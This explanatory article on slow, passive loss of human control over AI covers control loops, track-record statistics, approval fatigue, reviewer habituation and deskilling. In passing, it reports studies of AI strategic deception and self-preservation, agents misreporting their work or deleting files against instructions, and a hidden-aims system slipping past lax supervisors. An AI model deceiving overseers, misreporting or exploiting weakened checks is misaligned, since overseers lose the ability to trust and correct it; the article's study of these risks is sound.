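# Slow loss of control over AI: misplaced trust, overconfidence in control methods, and AI systems that shape one another

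## The scenario and where the idea comes from

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems whose behaviour matters to them. Slow loss of control builds up through many small steps, none of them decisive. Over decades, or perhaps a century, people hand more and more decisions to AI systems, including decisions about how to build the next systems, and cannot take those decisions back when they eventually want to. They keep handing over decisions because nothing has yet gone badly wrong and because they overestimate how well their means of control work.

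The term "loss of control" has no settled meaning. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviews definitions from the AI literature, defence, aviation and nuclear power, and finds none that a policymaker could readily act on. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares two definitions that have official standing. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, an expert survey of the science, uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. A slow loss of control would meet the EU's definition long before it met the report's.

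The expert survey also distinguishes active from passive loss of control. Loss of control is active when AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, and passive when people stop exercising meaningful oversight, perhaps because they trust the systems' decisions or because competitors are moving faster. Slow loss of control is mostly passive.

### Models, training and agents

Most of the AI systems in question are built on language models. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Training sets the numbers. In the first and largest stage, a program runs the model on an enormous body of writing, compares its prediction at each point with the word that actually came next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more likely. After trillions of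 these comparisons, the model can plausibly continue almost any text.

A second stage of training turns the model into an assistant. Developers give it sample answers to imitate. People or other models grade its attempts, programs check its solutions to maths and coding problems, and further training makes the better-graded behaviour more frequent. Developers choose the texts, graders and problems, but the training process sets the model's numbers, and nobody writes its behaviour down as a set of rules. No one can yet reliably predict from those numbers what the model will do in a situation unlike those in its training, so developers learn most of what they know about a model by watching what it does.

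An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. It is usually a language model run in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a file edit, then ordinary software executes the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice reads the answer before anyone acts on it, but someone who gives an agent a task may see only the finished job and a long log.

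Oversight means people watching what an AI system does and stepping in when needed. A control method is any means of keeping a system's behaviour within what people intend, such as training, testing, monitoring, human approval or shutdown. Alignment is the degree to which a system aims at what its developers and users intend. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that good enough safeguards might also control a system with the wrong aims. Their claim is about one system and its developer, and it is much less clear what follows for thousands of systems with different owners, each doing what its own owner intends.

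### The chain of steps

The scenario runs roughly as follows.

1. AI systems do well at small tasks that people can check, such as drafting letters or fixing faults in software, and people come to trust them.
2. People extend the trust to larger matters, where mistakes cost more and take longer to show. Lending and medical treatment are examples. So is the training of new AI systems.
3. Checks weaken while confidence in them stays high. Reviewers face more output than they can read, and fewer of them could do the work themselves, but the reviews still take place and seldom turn up anything serious.
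4. AI systems come to deal mostly with one another. One places orders, another fills them, and a third audits the accounts. Systems from different developers and different years also come to differ in character, in ways that nobody chose and few people track.
5. Something goes wrong, or people simply change their minds, and they find that they cannot reverse course. The old skills have gone, each system depends on others, and whoever switches off first loses ground to those who do not.

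It is reasonable to trust a machine that works, which is how people came to rely on lifts and autopilots. The argument depends on the claim that checks on AI weaken while people stay just as confident in those checks. If checking kept pace with the stakes, relying on AI would be like relying on any other automation, with accidents that could be repaired in the usual ways.

No step requires an AI system that plots against people. Barrett and colleagues point out that every AI component can work exactly as it was trained to and the whole can still reach a dangerous state because of how the components interact. A system with hidden aims of its own could still join late in the process. It would then need much less skill to get past supervisors who had stopped looking closely than it would have needed early on, when supervisors were alert and could do without it.

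The likelihood of such a system is a separate question. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies on eight properties that a power-seeking AI would need, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. They judged active loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, while the evidence leaned against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. No study scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real use, and the systems tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict is already old. It also doesn't cover passive loss of control, so doubts about scheming AI don't refute the slow scenario, and experiments that catch a model deceiving its testers do little to support it.

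### Butler, Turing and Wiener

The worry is older than computers. On 13 June 1863 the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler under the name "Cellarius". Butler, then a young sheep farmer and later a novelist, applied Darwin's new theory to watches and steam engines, with usefulness to people in place of natural selection, and concluded that human beings were creating their own successors. He expected machines to gain power gradually, without a revolt. They needed people to fuel and repair them and to build more of them, but people also depended on machines, and "day by day we are becoming more subservient to them". He thought machines would eventually keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and would on the whole treat them kindly.

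Butler closed by demanding the destruction of every machine. He added that if anyone called this impossible, that would prove the servitude had already begun. He returned to the theme in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country whose people destroyed their machines after a scholar convinced them that the machines would otherwise supplant them. The novel also describes the machines' change from servant to master as too gradual for anyone to notice.

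Butler's closing argument does not show that people have lost control, because people can depend on something that does not control them. No modern city could give up its sewers, for example, yet sewers do not control cities. Dependence leads to loss of control only when the thing people depend on also makes decisions they cannot correct. Butler's steam engines made no decisions, which helps explain why his prediction did not come true even as people grew more dependent on machinery over generations.

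Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, supplied part of what was missing, the idea that machines could improve through exchanges with one another in which people are at best listeners. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, Turing supposed that machines could think and considered what would follow. They would not die, and they could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". People would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines meant. Turing said we should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as *Erewhon* describes. However, he did not think the improvement would be slow, and expected machines to overtake human powers soon after the method had started.

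The mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common belief that people can always correct the machines they build. He cited a checkers (draughts) program that adjusted its strategy based on past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat its programmer. Wiener granted that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they built, but this understanding might come only long after the machine had finished its task, when criticism would be useless. He also thought Butler's fear was more reasonable in 1960 than in 1863, because the machines of Butler's time had involved only power, while the new ones involved some degree of thinking and communication.

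Near the end of the article, Wiener added that people, though too slow for fast machines, are also too quick and short-lived for processes such as political history or the growth of science, in which 50 years are like a day in one individual's life. Anyone inside such a process can contemplate only a small part of it. A loss of control that took a century would involve both problems. Each decision would happen too fast for its supervisors to follow, and the whole decline would be too long for any of them to see, because each new generation of supervisors would take the arrangements it inherited as normal.

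### Control as a loop

Wiener called human action "a feedback action", meaning that people steer by seeing the effect of what they have just done. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) build a general account of control on that idea. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not already certain to happen, and then to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens whatever anyone does. Achieving a goal takes a cycle of sensing, decision-making and intervention, repeated until the goal is reached. For people in charge of an AI system, it helps to treat understanding as a separate step. They must observe what the system does, understand it, decide what to do about it, and act in time.

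Observation can fail completely, or it can be biased, lack detail, or rely on indicators that lag behind events. An off switch is of little use to someone who has no information about when to press it. Wiener compared the result of failed observation to locomotor ataxia, an illness in which patients' muscles may be sound but they fall over because the brain receives no signal about where their limbs are.

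Understanding fails when people can see everything a system does but can't make sense of it. A complete log of an agent's actions, for example, may run to thousands of pages. Barrett and colleagues borrow a related engineering idea from the study of industrial accidents. Every controller works from a picture of the process it controls, and if the process has changed since that picture was formed, the controller's commands may be wrong. A supervisor who learned how last year's model behaved may have the same problem after an upgrade.

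Chin and colleagues list paralysis, rigidity and corrupted information among the causes of failure at the point of decision. AI can add to these causes, because people who rely on it for long enough may lose the skill of deciding, or may hand the decision to AI, as some courts have begun to do. Overestimating AI also does harm earlier, when people choose their goals. Chin and colleagues give the example of the chipmaker AMD, which in their account expected far more of an AI coding tool than it delivered.

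Finally, people can act too late or in the wrong place. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that runs automatically to maximize output. Its owner can go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

The loop needs every link, so moderate weakness in each makes the whole seriously weak. Suppose each of the four links works 95% of the time and fails independently of the others. The loop then works 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time. If each link slips to 80%, the loop works only about 41% of the time. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how control could decay a long way without any one person in the chain noticing much wrong.

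The loop must also have enough capacity, and enough different responses, for whatever disturbances arrive. Chin and colleagues call this requisite variety, a term from cybernetics. Courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence, or journals flooded with fake submissions, can lose control because of the volume alone, without any AI system gaining control.

The engineering version of this analysis works best on a single loop. Barrett and colleagues worked through one simple arrangement and left for later the cases with many AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or no single controller. The later steps of the slow scenario consist almost entirely of such cases.

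### One system or all of them

Losing control of one AI system is different from losing control of all of them. If a company's agent ignores instructions and starts deleting files, other people and systems can still notice, cut off its access and repair the damage. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises a scale that reflects this difference, proposed by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The scale runs from "deviation", where the harm falls short of national consequences, through "bounded" loss of control, where the damage is severe but people can with difficulty contain it, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible. The scale grades events, and during most of a slow loss there may be none to grade.

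Chin and colleagues consider any statement about control incomplete unless it says who has the control and at what level, and they treat individuals, organised groups and humanity as separate cases. Control can fail at a lower level and survive at a higher one. For example, a firm may be unable to correct its own agent while its government can still order the agent off the network. The slow scenario depends on the reverse also being possible. Every owner might keep a working off switch, yet nobody might be able to redirect the systems as a whole, because each system supplies the others and an owner who withdraws alone takes a loss and changes little else. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. By that definition, the world would count as fully under control as long as every developer could steer its own model,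 even if nobody could steer the overall outcome.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Early literature on AI safety mostly focused on a single moment when a sufficiently capable system would either stay under human control or escape it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this view the decisive hypothesis and sets out an alternative. Existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes such a catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It eliminates humans because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material.

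According to the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions build up and interact. Society can survive each one, but together they weaken its ability to absorb shocks, until some event triggers a collapse it cannot undo. The harm starts from many AI systems instead of one and spreads through particular channels, such as financial markets or the news, whereas a superintelligence would reach everything at once. It grows gradually, as each disruption makes the next one harder to correct.

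Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have ruined public debate, surveillance is everywhere, and household devices are a constant security risk. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust built up over earlier years prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

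She takes the hypothesis seriously partly because there is a precedent in climate change, which results from many carbon dioxide emissions that would each have little effect alone. She also draws on the study of networks, where one failed power station can bring down a grid. One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without wiping out humanity. She replies that none was as tightly connected as the present one, and cites how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region to the whole world. Another objection is that the process is too complex to predict. She agrees that it is complex, and argues that this calls for better monitoring. She also argues that researchers and regulators who treat "social" and "existential" risks separately will miss social harms that grow into existential ones.

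The reply about COVID-19 supports only part of the hypothesis. The pandemic shows that a local shock can spread worldwide within weeks, but the world then recovered, and under the hypothesis it would not. The rest of the case is a thought experiment combined with general facts about complex systems, and Kasirzadeh herself asks for simulations to test it. She fairly concludes that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one, but this leaves open how plausible either route is.

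Slow loss of control builds up in the way her hypothesis describes but ends differently. Her scenario needs a trigger, involves criminals, spies and bioterrorists, and ends in visible ruin. A slow loss of control needs only ordinary users with ordinary motives, and it could be complete while daily life continues as normal. Paul Christiano's failure stories and the "gradual disempowerment" described by Jan Kulveit and colleagues are more similar to it in this respect.

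Kasirzadeh recommends different precautions for the two hypotheses. She recommends central control of advanced AI development, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, to guard against a decisive catastrophe. For an accumulative one, she recommends many separate bodies that each monitor their own sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators track risk across the banking system. These bodies would have to recognise when the accumulated damage was nearing a critical threshold, and she lists how they could do this among the open questions.

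## How trust grows faster than the evidence for it

Trust in a system is calibrated when people rely on it as much as its reliability at the task warrants. Giving an agent a task because its last thousand tasks went well is a sensible way to try to calibrate trust. It goes wrong because a run of successes supports a weaker conclusion than most people draw from it, and because less careful checking makes the run look better.

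### What a record without failures proves

If an agent fails on a fraction p of its actions, and each action is independent of the others, its chance of completing n actions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent with a 0.3% failure rate therefore has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 actions without a failure (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Agents with higher failure rates are less likely to do so. By the usual statistical convention, a clean record of 1,000 actions therefore rules out failure rates above about 0.3%, but not lower ones.

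More generally, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Medical writers have discussed the rule since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug companies use it to estimate the maximum risk of side effects that never appeared in their trials. If an agent takes 100,000 actions a day and its first 1,000 approvals reveal no failures, the upper bound is about 300 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, perhaps zero, but 1,000 approvals are too few to show it.

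Many people settle for far fewer. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, criticise a common rule of thumb that an agent may work unattended after ten clean approvals. They work for a company that makes permission software for agents, but their argument needs only the formula above. Ten clean approvals leave a failure rate as high as 25.9% possible, so they can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the 3/n shortcut is too rough for such small numbers.) The 25.9% is an upper limit on the failure rate, not the chance that the next action will fail. Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put that chance at one in 12, or about 8%.

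Taneja and Weber start from the failure rate an agent's owner could tolerate and work out how many actions in a row the owner must approve. A rejection resets the count to zero, so the owner will usually have to review many more actions than that.

| Tolerable failure rate | Clean approvals needed in a row | Average approvals before such a run, if the agent fails at exactly that rate |
|---|---|---|
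| 10% | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |

Even the bottom row limits only the failure rate per action, so failures can still add up over many actions. An agent that fails on 0.5% of its actions will average five failures in 1,000 unattended actions, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

Researchers who test agents need similar numbers. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for a benchmark of agents that operate computer networks, calls for a few hundred clean runs in each test condition to support a claim that an agent does damage less than 1% of the time. A reported rate of 0% means little unless readers know how many trials there were and what counted as a trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares near-zero results that AI developers have published. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single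 task, while Anthropic and Google counted whole challenges with several attempts at each, so putting the results into the same formula would not give comparable answers.

### Rare tasks and new models

The formula assumes that future actions will resemble past ones. Suppose that 990 of an agent's 1,000 approved actions were edits to text files, and the other ten were deletions of customer data. The bound for the whole record is 0.3%, but for deletions alone it is 25.9%, because the record contains only ten of them. An owner who lets the agent delete data unattended on the strength of the whole record is relying on evidence about text edits.

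The tasks with the most at stake tend to come up least often. A company might approve thousands of small refunds for every change to its payroll system. If a task comes up once every working day, showing that a model fails at it less than 0.5% of the time would take more than two years without a failure, but developers now replace their leading models every few months.

When a new model replaces an old one under the same product name, the product's track record describes a model with different weights from a different training run. The record probably still counts for something, because successive models from one developer have much in common. But how much it should count depends on how alike the two models are on rare, important tasks, and the old record contains very little about those. Formal methods have the same gap. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical certificates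 that limit the chance of an agent completing a multi-step task, and warns that they hold only if the evidence carries over from the test to the real setting. Audits do not test that assumption, and a certified limit can change substantially if the assumption fails.

Taneja and Weber point out that removing the reviewer is another change, and one that is easy to overlook. Every approval in the record took place while a person was watching. If that person was stopping the bad actions, a clean run is partly evidence about the person. The owner needs to know how often the agent fails without review, and Taneja and Weber know of no way to work that out from the record alone.

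### When checking weakens, the record improves

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial reports that a drug had no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how many patients the trial followed, for how long, and how thoroughly its staff looked for side effects. With AI systems, how thoroughly people look for problems can change while the track record is still growing.

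The failure rate reviewers see is the true rate multiplied by the share of failures they catch. Suppose an agent fails on 2% of its actions and reviewers catch 80% of those failures, so they see failures in 1.6% of actions. If they then become busier and more trusting and catch only 20%, the rate they see drops to 0.4%, although the agent is as unreliable as before. They conclude that it makes a quarter of the mistakes it used to, which seems to justify checking even less. Meanwhile, the number of failures they miss has risen from 40 to 160 per 10,000 actions.

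Reviewers can't tell from the visible failure rate alone which situation they are in. If they see failures in 0.4% of actions and still catch 80% of all failures, the true rate is 0.5% and only one action in 1,000 goes wrong unnoticed. If they catch 20%, 16 actions in 1,000 go wrong unnoticed.

Poor detection also raises the 3/n bound. If reviewers catch only a fifth of failures and notice none, the bound is five times as high. In the earlier example, the bound after 1,000 clean approvals would be 1,500 failures a day instead of 300.

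Some failures come to light without review, such as when a program crashes or a customer complains, and these slow the growth of trust. Trust outgrows the evidence most where failures are silent or take years to show. For example, a lending system that approves slightly too many risky loans will look fine until the loans fall due.

Checking less is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a check costs $1 of a reviewer's time and catches 80% of failures, and each missed failure costs $100. If the true failure rate is 2%, a check prevents $1.60 in losses on average and is worth doing. At 0.5%, it prevents only 40 cents, so a sensible reviewer stops. The reviewers in the illustration would do the same calculation, but with the wrong failure rate. They would also be wrong to keep checking less after moving the agent to work where a failure costs $10,000, because even at a 0.5% failure rate, a check would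 then prevent $40 in losses on average.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

The loop depends on people checking less as successes pile up, and research on earlier kinds of automation gives reason to expect that they will. People tend to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence that it is wrong (automation bias), and to pay less attention to requests for permission after many routine ones (approval fatigue). *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces the broader concern to studies from the 1980s and 1990s, which found that people monitor a reliable machine less and then have trouble stepping in when it fails.

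Coding agents are a good place to look for approval fatigue because many of them ask the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, since most of the requests are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, so they don't approve everything it puts to them.

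Anthropic also had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

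Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers also had little reason to care, because they were not working on their own code, which could explain why they caught so few dangerous commands. It doesn't explain as easily why they caught fewer later on, when the setting hadn't changed, unless the more careless testers happened to have longer sessions.

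People who use these tools for work describe a similar but less extreme pattern. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee complained that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

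Even an attentive user may have little information for judging an agent's request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves anything hidden in the script. Because the paper examines only reports of trouble, these figures can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval works well.

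### A study of 400 code reviewers

Permission requests interrupt people in the middle of other work. Code review is a more deliberate check, in which someone reads a proposed change, called a pull request, before it goes into a project, and can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied what happened as reviewers gained experience with pull requests from AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. They used public records from open-source projects over about seven months of 2025, and selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

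The study puts each person's reviews in order and divides them into ten equal groups, or deciles, from earliest to latest.

| | Earliest decile | Latest decile |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines of code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals rose overall, with small falls along the way. Comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second half gives a smaller increase, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more likely to approve, 28% became less likely, and the rest did not change. The number of comments on particular lines fell by 22%. The typical wait between a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues rather than slower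 reading.

Approval rates rose for agents' work but not for people's. Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' work less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, they approved agents' work about 10 percentage points more often than people's, and approval of people's work had fallen to 29.1%. The comparison uses monthly averages and doesn't track individual reviewers across both kinds of work, although 728 reviewers appear in both sets.

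Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code deserved more trust. A growing backlog may have led them to approve pull requests after long delays. Or they may have stopped inspecting closely out of habit. Yu and colleagues favour habit, arguing that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. Instead, the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

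That argument is weaker than it looks, because Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and developers updated all four of the main agents in the study during 2025. Reviewers mostly comment on particular lines to point out problems, so if the agents' code improved, it would get more approvals and fewer of these comments, while approvals of human work would not rise. Some of the change may therefore have been rational.

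If the agents had simply improved, the date of a review should have predicted approval best, but the number of reviews a person had already done was a better predictor. The typical size of a pull request also hardly changed, so the agents were probably not just submitting easier work. This is the best evidence against that reading, but a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, which makes their effects hard to separate. A team that gains experience may also learn to give its agents better instructions.

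The result is also clearest for GitHub Copilot, where approvals rose by 9.1 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). For Devin, Codex and Cursor, the intervals include zero. Even in the latest decile, reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes they looked at, so few of them can have been approving everything automatically. Still, approvals rose by half within seven months, which is very quick compared with a scenario that plays out over decades.

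### Is oversight declining or changing form?

When people do less of one kind of checking, they may only have moved to another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) makes this case with usage data from Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, on about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user). Anthropic calls this a shift in strategy. New users approve each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

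Other evidence fits the idea that people have moved from supervising steps to setting direction. In a study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result once the agent has finished. If testers who approve commands one by one catch only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, people who stop approving each command may lose little protection.

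The interruption figures are weaker evidence of vigilance, though. When Anthropic grouped the reasons for interrupting, the largest group (32%) was users supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had what they needed. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may just be users changing a setting they had always disliked. Users who reach 750 sessions are also not a random sample of those who start.

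Among businesses and developers who build on Anthropic's models, people had some part in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a human when they didn't. Anthropic attributes the drop to approving every step becoming impractical as the number of steps grows. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves this kind of oversight least common on complex tasks, where mistakes can be hardest to spot.

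Dissanayake and colleagues asked 12 regular users of AI why they check its work less. The interviewees said they weighed the stakes of a task against the time they had, their interest in it and their confidence in the system. Much of the reduced checking was deliberate. One interviewee called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness, and others said they checked properly when the work mattered. Repeated success also led to less checking. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," said one. Some noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One recalled starting to check again when an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

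The researchers then had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. In a billing task, for example, the code failed to subtract refunds. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, and they checked further in 65 of the 71 usable cases. They still fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71 (39%).

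In 23 of the 65 cases with further checking, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning an example they already had or asking the agent to check its own work. In five, they tested a real risk unrelated to the defect. In 35, they produced evidence that could reveal the error, but in five of those they did not recognise it, which is close to the usual definition of automation bias. Participants were usually confident even when they missed the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 cases.

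Participants seemed to check more carefully after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task whose tests had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the difference is no more than suggestive. If it holds up, visible failures do less to slow the feedback loop than it seemed, because an occasional one would restore careful checking for only a short time.

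Requiring people to check an AI's work does not ensure that they do it well, because a click on "confirm" does not show whether they read the material. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, built a system for reviewing scientific literature that would not continue until a person had confirmed its search strategy, choice of papers and final report. After about 15 minutes with it, 35% of 63 users rated their trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked further as high. These ratings measure attitudes after a short trial, and users might act differently in a real review. The statement about trusting unchecked summaries was also the lowest-rated of the positive statements in the questionnaire, so many users remained doubtful.

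Most of the evidence that oversight has merely changed form consists of counts of approvals, interruptions and comments. These counts do not measure the share of failures people catch, which drives the feedback loop. Measuring that share requires errors that the researchers already know about, as in the two experiments with planted faults. Participants caught 13.6% of the faults in one experiment and 39% in the other. Both experiments used artificial, low-stakes tasks, so neither figure is a good estimate for working professionals, but the results do not support the idea that people who stay involved will notice what matters.

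In the programming experiment, people who often handed work to AI agents were no better at finding the defects than people who rarely did. Programming skill made more difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven people each. This kind of oversight depends on people who could have done the work themselves, and they may lose that ability if agents do most of it.

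## How supervisors lose the ability to supervise

Approval fatigue makes supervisors less careful. But even careful supervisors can fail, because watching a machine do a job gives them little practice at doing it themselves. Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

### The ironies of automation

Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest and gains two new duties, checking that the machine is working properly and taking over when it isn't.

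Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of watching a machine do the work, an expert may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge thought people learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute.

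The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. But an operator responding to a sudden alarm has to act on very little information. An alarm also usually means something has already gone wrong, so the out-of-practice operator faces an unusual problem that would be hard even for an expert.

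Monitoring an automated system is also hard. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. The owner installed the machine because it makes some decisions faster or better than the operator. The operator therefore can't check those decisions one by one and can only judge whether they seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

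More reliable machines make the problem worse, because operators get regular practice only when alarms are frequent. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training. During a long run without failures, people come to trust a system more while losing practice at correcting it.

### The user as overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that argues from other people's research. They start by noting that the person who supervises an agent is usually also its user. A plant operator's job is to watch the plant, but an agent's user wants a finished task, and every check delays it. The same user is supposed to judge whether each step is accurate and safe, and to foresee its possible consequences.

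Users also have far too much to check, because an agent produces written reasoning, plans, commands and messages to other agents faster than anyone can read them. To judge one step, the user has to remember the goal, the current state of the work and what the agent has already done. Users may be unable to answer even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan. They can't safely rely on the agent's own summary, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did. Experienced developers resort to shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

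Developers train models partly on people's ratings and approvals. An alert reviewer might reject a weak plan that a tired one approves because it reads well. If training treats the tired reviewer's approval as a success, it rewards whatever made the plan easy to approve, such as a confident summary or the omission of awkward details. Without anyone intending it, the next model's work is then harder to review carefully, reviewers get worse at reviewing it, and their feedback deteriorates further.

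Mitchell and colleagues call this loop potential and cite no case in which anyone has observed a full cycle. There is evidence for parts of it, including research in which users preferred models that flattered them. Developers also use other models as graders. This reduces the effect of tired human reviewers, but it also makes human feedback less able to correct a model that is going wrong.

Their evidence doesn't fully support their slogan, "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of the research they cite is about people who used AI for their own work. It doesn't separate the effect of supervising a machine from the effect of no longer doing the task, and some of it relies on self-reports. Tests of people working without the machine provide better evidence of deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the task.

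### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have supervised automation for longer than almost anyone. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator with various automatic systems switched off. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and its guidance display turned off.

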